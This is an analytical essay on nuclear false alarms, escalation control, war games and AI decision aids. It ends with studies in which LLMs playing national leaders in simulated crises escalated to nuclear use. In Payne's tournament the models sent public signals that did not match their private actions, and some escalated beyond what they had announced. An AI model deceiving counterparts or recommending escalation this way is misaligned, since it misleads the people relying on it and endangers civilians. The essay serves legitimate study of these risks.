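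### Petrov's five missiles and the Norwegian rocket

The Soviet Union had radars that might give its leaders 15 minutes of warning, and in 1983 it added satellites to extend that to about 30. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), one of the new satellites lined up with the sun and an American missile field in Montana shortly after midnight on 26 September. High clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors, and the system reported one launch and eventually five.

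Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker that checked these warnings, judged the alarm false because it showed only five missiles and he expected an American attack to be massive. Ground radars also showed nothing, according to the website Russia Matters. Petrov still could not relax until the time when the missiles would have landed, about 23 minutes later according to an account in the National Security Archive.

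On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar crew picked up a four-stage research rocket off Norway, launched to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice never reached the crew. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's height and range closely matched those of an American Trident missile. Some Russian accounts add that a single missile could have been meant to explode high up and blind the radars before a larger attack. Officers saw within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

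Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. President Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, and one former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) presents such accounts alongside the view of Podvig, who doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Podvig also points out that Russia's practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on its soil before retaliating, and rates the danger at about 3 out of 10.

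The reasons for doubting the warnings in these cases would be much weaker between A and B. Five missiles would have been an implausibly small opening attack in a Soviet-American war, but they would be a large attack from a state with 20 launch units. In 1979 and 1980 a clear radar screen was good evidence that no attack was under way, because the radars were working, but A's screen might be clear because B has destroyed the radar.

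### How often an alarm would be right

The chance that an alarm is right depends on how likely an attack was beforehand, as well as on the quality of the sensors. By Bayes' rule, it is the chance of a true alarm divided by the total chance of an alarm, true or false. The chance of a true alarm is the prior chance of attack times the detection rate, and the chance of a false alarm is the chance of no attack times the false-alarm rate.

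Suppose the chance of attack on a peacetime day is 1 in a million, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. If an alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 percent, because attacks are far rarer than false alarms.

Suppose that in the war between A and B, the chance of attack on a given day is 10 percent. The warning system detects 99 percent of attacks, but its damaged sensors give a false alarm on 5 percent of days without one. Over 1,000 days, there would be 100 days with an attack, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also give 45 false alarms on the other 900 days. About 69 percent of its alarms (99 out of 144) would therefore be real.

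| Situation | Chance of attack that day | False alarms on quiet days | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| War | 10% | 5% | 69% |
| War, with a leader who thinks an attack is as likely as not | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Early ceasefire | 1% | 5% | 17% |

An alarm is therefore much more likely to be correct in wartime than in peacetime, even though the sensors are worse. But a wartime alarm is still too unreliable for launch on warning, because if A fires whenever the alarm sounds, nearly one launch in three will be at a country that had not attacked that day.

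The risk continues during a ceasefire. If false alarms occur on 5 percent of quiet days, the chance of at least one in ten such days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If the ceasefire has cut the daily chance of attack to 1 percent, an alarm will be false about five times in six. But A's leader cannot measure that chance, and a frightened leader who puts it at 50 percent will treat the same alarm as 95 percent likely to be real.

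A second, independent sensor helps a great deal, and knowing whether it still works can be almost as useful as having it. If A's radar is as good as its first sensor and both give the alarm, the chance of a real attack rises from 69 percent to about 98 percent. If a working radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But if there is an even chance that B has knocked the radar out and A can't tell, a blank screen lowers the chance of a real attack only to about 53 percent.

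### What AI could add

Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that an AI model could search sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to broken equipment. In June 1980, a simple comparison between what NORAD's computers received and what they sent out would have exposed the bad chip, and NORAD added such a check afterwards. Its first automatic fix, a software trap that engineers installed after 3 June, had failed to stop the false data on 6 June.

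Models could also distinguish real missiles from other objects. In 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the U.S. Space Force that used speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks. Another approach is to compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches.

Sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors, is the more ambitious use. In 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and pick out connections that analysts might miss. Fusion could make A less dependent on any single radar. It could also repeat the weakness of 1979, when NORAD's combined display was wrong and officers found out only because they also had the separate feeds. A fused system should therefore keep the separate feeds visible to people.

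Damage assessment may be the safest use of AI, because a wrong answer is easier to catch. Models can compare satellite photographs from before and after a strike and mark the buildings that have changed. Relief workers already use such models after earthquakes and fires. Nobody has been able to train one on photographs of a modern city after a nuclear explosion, so people would have to check its estimates against reports from the ground.

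### How AI could mislead

Warning models have almost no real nuclear attacks to learn from, so their developers have to rely on data from peacetime missile tests, conventional wars and simulations. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the U.S. State Department, lists gaps in training data among the main technical risks, along with enemy interference and the unpredictable ways in which several AI systems might affect one another. Training on simulations could also lead to false alarms. The false attack in the 1979 alarm was one of the Pentagon's own exercise scenarios, so a model trained on those scenarios would probably have classed it as real, with high confidence.

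Suppose a new model cuts A's false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent. In the wartime example, an alarm is then right about 92 percent of the time. But if the model reached 1 percent only in peacetime tests and the true rate in war is still 5 percent, an alarm is right only 69 percent of the time. A's leader would be more willing to fire on a warning, even though the warnings were no more reliable than before.

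B can also try to deceive the model by flying decoys that look like missiles or corrupting the data that A trains it on. Forging images and video would be easier. In March 2022 hackers posted a fake video on a Ukrainian news site in which President Zelensky told soldiers to surrender. In May 2023 a fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the American stock market. Neither fooled people for long, but both targets could deny them publicly. If a forged video shows B's launchers leaving their shelters during a ceasefire, B may have no trusted way to deny it within the hour. The forger could also be a third party that wants the war to continue.

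People may trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Students without a computer aid caught 97 percent of the key events. Students with an aid caught only 59 percent of the events it failed to flag, although their instruments showed those events correctly.

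In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. People identified an aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests a short course on AI could make officers worse at judging its advice. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and no published experiment has tested nuclear warning crews on a real shift.

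The same problem has occurred in real operations. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

Crews can also learn to ignore a machine that is often wrong. Brown told Carter in 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead someone to dismiss a real one. Wartime sensors that give a false alarm every few weeks could quickly have that effect. Podvig adds that a puzzled officer in 1980 could phone NORAD and ask what its people saw, but if an AI system had drawn up the picture, they might not know how the system had arrived at it.

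### Whether AI would buy time or use it up

The better argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time to decide. Hays suggests that clearer warning data would leave room for longer conferences with more people. McDonnell and colleagues also list longer decision time among the possible benefits of AI, but list shorter decision time among its risks.

The same software could give a leader more time to check an alarm or lead the military to expect a faster launch. Suppose a missile from B takes eight minutes to reach A, and A's officers need six minutes to judge whether an alarm is real, about as long as the Americans took in 1979. That leaves A's leader two minutes. If a model cut the assessment to two minutes, the leader would have six, enough to check a second sensor or call B. Alternatively, A's generals could write the faster assessment into their plans and expect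 a launch order by minute four. Which of these happens depends on A's rules for launching, not on the software. A government that has decided to wait for the explosion before responding gains far more time than any model could give it, and proposals for such delays belong with peacetime preparation.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brought opportunities as well as risks, and urged nuclear states to commit to human control. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), they see modest progress since then, mainly because China agreed to human control alongside the United States in November 2024. They report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting the command system from hackers. The Pentagon is focusing on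 AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, and it used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in its operations in Iran.

AI could still enter nuclear warning through the ordinary intelligence summaries that worry Shanahan. Agahi cites the same war in Iran, in which a strike on a school in Minab killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

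The hours after an explosion may matter more for ending a war than the minutes before it. Once the missile has landed, A's leader no longer has to decide how to respond before impact, though they may fear that another is coming. If an AI model maps the damage in 20 minutes instead of three hours, analysts can use the time saved to check the map. A's leader might then learn that B hit an airfield and not the city beside it before anyone has chosen a target for retaliation.

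## Choosing a response that leaves room to stop

Suppose State A's leader has a damage map and trusts it. State B's most recent weapon hit the airfield, and most of the city beside it is still standing. A can now hold back its nuclear weapons, reply with conventional ones, match B's strike, hit B harder, or try to destroy B's remaining weapons. The reply has to convince B that firing again would be a mistake. It also has to leave B with something to lose and a leader who can order a halt, and the most destructive replies tend to fail this second requirement.

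### Five possible replies

Making no nuclear reply ends the nuclear exchange at once if B already has what it wanted. A could accept a ceasefire on B's terms or fight on with conventional forces. But B, having gained from one strike, may try another. In war games about Taiwan, some American teams fought on conventionally after Chinese nuclear strikes, and *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) found that this invited more strikes. Global Security Review's *A Nuclear Umbrella in Peril* describes a different outcome in an exercise about Korea, where North Korea used a low-yield weapon on South Korean forces and the United States did not use its own nuclear weapons. Kim Jong Un stayed in power and could claim a victory, which may be a failure of deterrence, but the war ended.

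A could respond with conventional weapons, for example by sinking B's ships or wrecking the base that launched the strike. This keeps A's nuclear weapons in reserve as a threat, and A can speed up or halt the attacks from one day to the next. It only works if A's conventional forces are strong enough to matter to B. A conventional bomb on a leader's palace may also alarm B more than a nuclear one on a warship.

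A matching strike, say two weapons on two of B's airfields, prevents B from gaining an advantage without loss and offers an obvious place to stop, since the two sides are even. But they may disagree about what counts as even. Suppose each government honestly tries to match the other but judges the damage to its own side to be 50% greater than the enemy intended. A fires two weapons, which B judges equal to three, so B fires three. Rounding up to whole weapons, A then fires five, B eight and A twelve, for a total of 30 weapons in five strikes. If each launch unit fires one weapon, A has used 19 units and has one left, and it still thinks it has been fair throughout.

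A larger strike aims to convince B that it will do worse than its opponent in every further round. Strategists call the ability to do this escalation dominance, and the political scientist Matthew Kroenig has argued for a version of it in the case of Taiwan. The larger strike should work on a leader who can accept losing, but one who expects defeat to mean prison or death may keep fighting anyway.

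The last choice is to try to disarm B, which strategists call a counterforce strike. The appeal is that any launcher A destroys can't hit A's cities. Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of finding each of B's 20 units and a 90 percent chance of destroying each one it finds. Each unit then has an 81 percent chance of being destroyed, and about four will probably survive. The chance that A destroys all 20 is 0.81 to the power of 20, or about 1.5 percent. If A needs one of its own units for each target, it will also have used up its whole reserve. B's leader would then have about four units left, a devastated country and nothing more to fear from A's nuclear weapons.

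### Ladders, limits and hostages

Intra-war deterrence assumes that two enemies at war can still share an interest in keeping the war from getting worse. Its best-known illustration is the ladder in *On Escalation* (1965) by the American strategist Herman Kahn, which has 44 rungs from a minor crisis to "spasm" war, in which both sides fire everything. Deliberate local nuclear use begins at rung 21, so more than half the rungs are above it. Kahn marked thresholds where leaders might pause, including one before attacks on the enemy's homeland and another before a campaign against cities. Cancian quotes his advice on de-escalating, which was that neither side should try to force an unconditional surrender and that negotiations should begin when the war does.

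Kahn had in mind two superpowers an ocean apart. Neighbours such as A and B have fewer points at which they can pause escalation, because a battlefield strike may land in one country's homeland.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that for enemies to agree on a limit without talking, the limit has to be conspicuous, like a river or a complete ban on a type of weapon. "No nuclear weapons" is a good limit because everyone can see when somebody breaks it. A limit of three small nuclear weapons would be worse, because each side would have to guess that the other had chosen three. A and B have already used nuclear weapons, so the next best limit is probably "no cities."

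Schelling also described cities as hostages. A's threat to destroy a city can restrain B only while the city is standing. Once A has destroyed it, B has one less reason to hold back. The threat therefore depends on a promise that the city will be safe if B stops. This is an argument for keeping weapons in reserve and pausing between strikes so that B's leader has time to find out what has happened and think.

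In 1962 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly proposed sparing Soviet cities if the Soviet Union spared American ones. The Kennedy administration soon backed away. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, the speech frightened the public by making it sound possible to fight a nuclear war, and the generals asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles to carry out the policy. The line between attacking military targets and attacking cities is also blurry, because military targets can be inside cities. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website, calls it a myth that aiming at weapons would always spare cities.

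Desmond Ball expected control to fail after several tens of explosions, and he thought Soviet military writers showed little interest in graduated exchanges. Alain Enthoven, a former Pentagon official, went further in 1975, arguing that a nuclear war has no recognisable stopping points once it starts. Cancian contrasts this with the strategist Bernard Brodie's point that governments in the Second World War could tell tactical from strategic bombing when they wanted to.

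Peacetime exercises suggest that an enemy could misunderstand a limited strike. American and Soviet forces held more than 200 land-based nuclear exercises between 1950 and 1990. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found that the message one side intended rarely reached the other, while unintended messages were common. Officials had weeks to study those signals, but B's leader would have only hours to interpret a nuclear explosion. A should therefore assume that B will misread a strike unless A also explains it in words.

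### American guidance on ending a war

The first American war plans called for one enormous attack. In January 1974 President Nixon signed a directive, NSDM-242, that asked for smaller options. If war came, the main aim was to end it early, at the lowest feasible level of conflict and on terms acceptable to the United States and its allies. The strikes were to show a will to resist and a wish for restraint. Planners were to spare some vital targets at first but keep them under threat, and to control the pace of attacks so that the enemy had chances to reconsider. This reasoning is close to Schelling's. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary who carried out the directive, had developed the idea at RAND, the research institute where Kahn and Schelling had also worked.

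President Carter's directive of July 1980, PD-59, kept the limited options but put more emphasis on fighting. American forces had to be able to deny the Soviet Union its war aims and inflict losses greater than its gains. The target list included Soviet military command. Carter's officials argued that Soviet leaders cared most about their own power and survival, so threatening these would deter them best.

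President Reagan's directive of October 1981, NSDD-13, continued this approach. In May 1982 the *New York Times* reported on a secret Pentagon planning document that required American forces to "prevail" and force the Soviet Union to seek an early end to the war on terms favourable to the United States. Nixon had asked only for acceptable terms. Terms acceptable to one side can also be acceptable to its enemy, but if both governments insist on favourable terms, the war cannot end until one of them loses.

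The planners saw the difficulty with attacking command. Ball wrote in 1983 that the American war plan included "withholds", groups of targets that a president could order the forces to spare, such as national command centres and population centres. So a president could in principle have fought a limited war and left Moscow's leaders alive to end it, though it is doubtful that anyone could have kept to that plan after the first hundred explosions.

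Recent public documents are milder and vaguer. The Nuclear Posture Reviews of 2018 and 2022, from the first Trump administration and the Biden administration, both promised that the United States would try to end any conflict with the least possible damage and on the best achievable terms. In November 2024 the Pentagon published a short account of President Biden's guidance on using nuclear weapons. The guidance directed planners to prepare to deter Russia, China and North Korea at the same time, making more use of conventional forces. It also kept the policy of aiming at military targets and not deliberately at civilians. None of these documents describes how a president would get from a limited strike to a ceasefire.

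### The dispute over Russian doctrine

Russian officers have written about using a few nuclear weapons to stop a war that Russia is losing. Three of them, Levshin, Nedelin and Sosnovsky, set out a scheme in the journal *Voennaya Mysl* in 1999. It began with a demonstration strike on an empty area or a minor target and moved on to larger attacks, each meant to persuade the enemy to give up. Russia had weak conventional forces at the time, and NATO had just bombed Serbia.

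American officials came to call this idea "escalate to de-escalate". The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review treated it as something Russia might well try, and used it to justify a new low-yield warhead for submarines. Sceptics such as Olga Oliker and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard replied that an article by three officers was not state policy. Russia's published doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack or a conventional one that threatened the existence of the state.

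Russia's official wording is consistent with both views. Under its 2020 deterrence policy, one purpose of nuclear deterrence was to end hostilities on terms acceptable to Russia and its allies. That could describe a plan for a limited strike, or simply mean that a frightened enemy is more likely to negotiate. The November 2024 version lowered the threshold for nuclear use in response to a conventional attack to a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Michael Kofman, Anya Fink and Jeffrey Edmonds took a middle position after studying a large body of Russian military writing for the research organisation CNA in 2020. They found that limited nuclear use is a real part of Russian thinking about managing a war, usually after conventional strikes and threats have failed, and that Russian writers don't assume it would work.

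That middle reading seems the most likely. If it is right, a Western leader would have to judge whether a single Russian nuclear explosion was an invitation to stop or the first step in a longer campaign. The 2020 policy and Nixon's directive also state nearly the same aim, which is to end a war early on acceptable terms. Each government expected the other to find those terms acceptable too.

### Whether to spare the enemy's command

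In conventional war, attacking the enemy's headquarters and communications makes good sense. Cimbala cites the 1991 Gulf War, when American strikes on Iraqi command helped to win quickly and saved lives on both sides. A similar argument applies to nuclear war. In *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* (2020), the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken recalls that American planners expected a Soviet attack to open with strikes on Washington and the telephone network, so that the American response would be poorly coordinated and weaker. If A were sure that B's leader was about to order an all-out launch, cutting the leader's link to B's forces in time could save A's cities.

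Cimbala argues that this success would almost certainly make the war harder to end. The strike splits B's forces into isolated groups, some of which may never receive an order to stand down. With the political leaders dead or cut off, power passes at least temporarily to the army and the security services. Civilian leaders might need considerable time and at least the appearance of a ceasefire to regain power, but A needs them in charge before there can be a ceasefire.

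A would also have to be very sure about the timing. A strike before B orders an attack kills the person who might have decided not to fire, while a strike just after the order kills the only person who could call the attack off. And if B's crews have orders to fire when they lose contact, the strike sets off the attack that A wanted to prevent.

Still, American plans have long included such targets. *The End of Nuclear Warfighting*, by Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, says the plans cover enemy leaders and the command systems that support nuclear forces.

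Bracken wants governments to separate attacks meant to destroy communications from attacks on other targets that also damage them, and to weigh that damage as they now weigh harm to civilians. He doesn't propose a ban, so a commander could still bomb an important target beside a nuclear radio station, but would have to show that it was worth the risk. He worries that American forces plan to attack communications routinely, without considering escalation, and that civilian leaders may not realise this. They might approve strikes as "conventional" without knowing what else the target is for.

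An attack can seriously disrupt communications even when the attackers aren't trying to. On 11 September 2001, according to Bracken, it took 14 minutes and three requests from NORAD to get a civil aviation official onto the Pentagon's emergency call, and the official who joined knew nothing about the emergency procedures.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, analysed this danger in modern equipment in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many satellites, radars and radio links, including the AEHF satellites, serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An attacker may hit one for an ordinary military reason, such as blinding a missile defence, and make the other side fear a nuclear attack. If the damaged equipment was part of the warning system, the other side will also find it harder to rule one out.

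The Taiwan war games provide some evidence against Acton. Cancian reports that American teams hit dual-use command sites in two games, disrupted Chinese satellites in two, and sank Chinese missile submarines in two. No Chinese team seriously considered a nuclear reply to these attacks, and the players always concluded that China could still retaliate. This is only partly reassuring, because the players could follow China's nuclear forces on a board of coloured 3D-printed models, which a real leader who had just lost contact with a satellite would not have. China in 2028 would also have hundreds of warheads to spare, while B has 20 launch units, so every loss would matter to B.

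A sensible rule for A would be to leave B's top leaders, their main bunker and at least two of their links to the forces alone, and to tell B that it is doing so. B's leader can't order 20 crews to stand down over a network that A has destroyed. But B can use the protected links to run its conventional war, and might park launchers beside the bunker. A also has to know which links matter, which is hard when B keeps them secret.

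### Three war games with human players

Since nobody has fought a war like this, governments and researchers have run war games with human players. The most famous is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran at the National War College in June 1983. Schelling helped to design it, about 200 people took part, and it used real American war plans. Bracken, who was there, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly played their own roles by telephone.

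By his account, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes, expecting the Soviet side to see the danger and stop. The Soviet team saw the strikes as an attack on its country and responded with a huge attack of its own. About half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges, and at least as many more would later die from radiation and hunger. Bracken credits the game with ending loose talk of limited nuclear war in the Reagan administration. However, the game was run only once, and much of what the public knows about it comes from participants' memories.

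CSIS, a think tank, and MIT tried to get round that weakness by running the same game 15 times. In their scenario, China invades Taiwan in 2028. The 85 players, about a third of them senior officers, officials or scholars, acted as military commanders for China, the United States and Japan. Each turn covered three and a half days. Players could only recommend nuclear strikes, but the organisers secretly approved every request to study what followed. At the end of each turn, a team could send the other side a note offering a ceasefire.

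The Chinese teams usually did well at first and then ran short of ships and supplies. In seven games they recommended nuclear strikes to rescue the invasion, typically with 12 to 30 weapons. The American reply strongly affected how these games ended.

| American reply | Games | How the game ended |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | 2 | Ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| Strike Chinese forces on Taiwan | 1 | Return to roughly the situation before the war |
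| Strike Chinese nuclear forces | 1 | Ceasefire, with China holding part of Taiwan |
| Strike cities, or military targets inside them | 3 | General nuclear war, with hundreds of millions dead |

In an eighth game, an American team that wrongly believed it was losing fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, expecting China to give in. China fired back with what it had left, several million Americans died, and the United States then accepted a Chinese foothold on Taiwan. Matthew Cancian's later article, *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), explains that mobile missiles survived both large strikes on China's nuclear forces. The Chinese teams then gradually destroyed several American cities until they got the terms they wanted.

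The eight-warhead strike on Chinese troops in Taiwan came closer to working than any other nuclear response in these games. It removed what China had gained by using nuclear weapons and did not hit the mainland. CSIS recommends that the United States prepare plans for such strikes. But one success is weak evidence for a policy that begins with eight nuclear explosions on the island the United States is defending, especially since no team represented Taiwan.

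The Atlantic Council's Guardian Tiger III exercise gives a closer view of how a limited exchange can go wrong. *Preparing for and countering limited nuclear attacks in East Asia* (Garlauskas, Park and Imai, 2026) is the organisers' account of the three-day exercise, which involved more than a hundred people from seven countries. The scenario was a war with North Korea in 2032, played once over four turns.

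A North Korean torpedo with a nuclear warhead sank a South Korean warship. The allies wanted a firm non-nuclear reply, so they destroyed the Kim family's villa complex at Wonsan and made clear that they weren't trying to kill Kim. The North Korean team considered this far worse than a nuclear strike on one of its ships or ports. It set off a thermonuclear weapon over a disputed island, then knocked out Osan air base with a very small one.

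The allies answered with a limited nuclear and conventional attack in south-eastern North Korea and an ultimatum. The team playing North Korea rejected the ultimatum and struck Kunsan air base with several tactical nuclear weapons. It called the strike proportional, because the allies had hit its nuclear-capable missiles and the base held nuclear-capable aircraft. The allies then attacked North Korea's nuclear forces and command to end the regime, which triggered retaliation that North Korea had ordered in advance. The organisers stopped the exercise there.

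For most of the game, both sides thought they were acting with restraint. The organisers had warned players early on that people who are losing take bigger risks, but the warning made no visible difference. Players on the North Korean, Chinese and Russian teams complained that the Americans dismissed their proposals without considering them, including ones that would have reduced the danger. The American teams spent so much time responding to the last attack that they hardly prepared for the next one.

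Other exercises suggested that a nuclear war might stay limited but be hard to end. The Heritage Foundation (2026) had 15 participants in two teams play out a war over Taiwan, and concluded in *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* that the fighting could stay below an all-out exchange but might prove indecisive and drag on. CNAS likewise found that the two sides might keep trading tactical strikes without reaching general nuclear war. That outcome is better than Proud Prophet's, but a longer war leaves more time for accidents and misreadings.

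### How far to trust the games

We can't use these games to estimate how likely any ending is. The CSIS organisers approved every nuclear request, but a president might refuse some. In Guardian Tiger III, the scenario gave North Korea grounds for a new nuclear attack at the start of every turn, so the game is weak evidence of whether a real North Korea would have stopped after one. In all of these games, the players made decisions without the danger or loss of family that leaders could face in a real war.

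Even the best of these war games produce too few results to support firm conclusions. All three American attacks on Chinese cities led to general nuclear war. But even if a third of such attacks would really end some other way, three games would all end in general nuclear war about 30 percent of the time, since two-thirds cubed is 0.296. AI models can play such a game thousands of times, which solves the problem of sample size, but they may not play as people would.

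Games are better at exposing bad assumptions. The allied players in Guardian Tiger III thought a villa was a modest target, and no briefing had corrected them before the other team reacted. A's leader could test a proposed strike the same way, by asking people who know B well to play its government for an hour before anyone fires.

The CSIS designers had to add the ceasefire notes because without them every game could have continued to total nuclear war. Each note offered one of four ready-made settlements, sometimes with changes, and an umpire made sure it arrived. A and B would have to write their own terms and find a way to deliver them.

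## Using AI models for advice in a nuclear crisis

Before State A's leader chooses a reply, staff officers will summarise the intelligence, forecast what B might do next and write a short list of options. A large language model could help with all three tasks. The leader would still decide, so A could truthfully claim to have kept human control. But the model would have affected what the leader knew and which options they considered.

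Suppose 40 reports have come in since B's last strike, and one of them suggests that the crew who fired had lost contact with their commanders. A model summarizing the reports on one page might leave this one out because nothing else confirms it, and the leader would then assume that B's government had ordered the strike. If the summary also includes a forecast that B will probably fire again within six hours, waiting will look reckless to the leader, whatever the forecast is based on. And if the staff ask for the three best options, the model may leave out the option of not replying with nuclear weapons, which a tired leader is unlikely to ask about if nobody mentions it.

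### RAND's Ivans and Sams

Software that works through nuclear decisions is much older than language models. In the early 1980s RAND began replacing the players in its war games with computer programs. *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983) describes a system in which two decision models, called Red Agent and Blue Agent, played the opposing sides while another model worked out the results of the fighting. Analysts could rerun such a game as often as they liked with one assumption changed.

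*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) explains how to build a model of a country's leadership. Nobody knew how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war, so RAND built several alternative Soviet models, called Ivans, and several American ones, called Sams. To build an Ivan, an analyst wrote a short essay on its world view and temperament, filled in a checklist on matters such as its willingness to use nuclear weapons, and then turned both into a large number of if-then rules. One rule made an Ivan predict a conventional war in Europe if NATO was mobilising.

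The program applied its rules in a set order. It assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about the opponent, projected what would happen next, set objectives and picked a war plan. It tested the plan in a simulation before carrying it out. The rules were written in something close to English, so an analyst who knew little about programming could read and change them. The program could also give a basic explanation of each decision.

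One purpose of this work was to study how a war might end. Davis and colleagues complained that earlier research on this consisted mostly of essays and oversimplified calculations. Writing a rule for when a leader will stop fighting requires specifying which losses matter and how large they must be, details that an essay can omit. To illustrate the reasoning they wanted, they described a leader who has achieved most of his aims, sees large risks and little prospect of further progress, and decides to wind down the fighting. *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* (Davis, 1989) gives an example in which the rigour of writing such models changed basic ideas about escalation and de-escalation.

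Nobody could check an Ivan against a real nuclear war. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, accepts this and argues that the models are useful mainly because they make reasoning explicit. Davis used this approach to list "dangerous ideas" that could lead someone to strike first, such as the belief that total war is inevitable and imminent. People find it hard to accept information that contradicts what they already think, so a leader who believes total war is imminent might dismiss a genuine offer to end the war. Davis wanted staff to prepare displays in advance to counter such ideas.

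Thirty years later Davis still worried that decision aids would favour a military view of the problem, for example by concentrating on how many weapons each side would have left. He wrote that better aids would also show the devastation, what the remaining forces could usefully do, and how much the results depended on assumptions. A leader should be able to see, for instance, how certain it was that an attack was under way.

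An LLM doesn't need hand-written rules, and it can respond to situations its developers never thought of. But an analyst can't inspect it and find the rule that made it recommend a strike. If asked, it will write a fluent justification, but this is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the recommendation. To learn how an LLM would advise a government, researchers mostly have to give it scenarios and see what it recommends.

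### Payne's tournament

Two studies from 2024 started this line of research. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five LLMs play eight invented countries over 14 simulated days. All five were prone to sudden escalation, occasionally including the use of nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained with human feedback, was the worst. Max Lamparth and colleagues had LLMs and national security experts respond to a simulated US-China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' answers.

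*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a much longer test. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

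In each turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that were adapted from Kahn's ladder and ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a score, but the models saw only the descriptions.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a side took an action on the nuclear part of the ladder, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only that side learned that the change was an accident.

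| Model | Games at the level of tactical nuclear use or above | Games at the level of strategic threats or above | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident, after choosing a final warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. It did so once, on turn 4 of a game whose scenario included a warning that the enemy was about to strike first.

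Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its games and lost every time it played another model. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won 75 percent of them. In its written reasoning on the last turn of one game, it described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat". Claude did worse with deadlines, winning only a third of those games against other models, compared with all of its open-ended ones.

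The deadline may not have caused all of this. Payne gave deadlines only to certain scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government, which are frightening even without a deadline. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the threat. But a real crisis would probably involve both. A staff officer who types "the leader must decide within the hour" might unintentionally get more aggressive advice.

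The models in Payne's study were also poor at forecasting their opponent's next action. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On Payne's scale, only 97 points separate a diplomatic protest from all-out conventional war. The models made some of their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as bluffs, partly because GPT-5.2 had shown restraint earlier. Just afterwards, GPT-5.2 escalated and the game ended.

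The public signals would also have been a poor basis for a ceasefire. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, which made it look trustworthy, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. After a nuclear action, such as a threat or a strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

### The 95 percent figure

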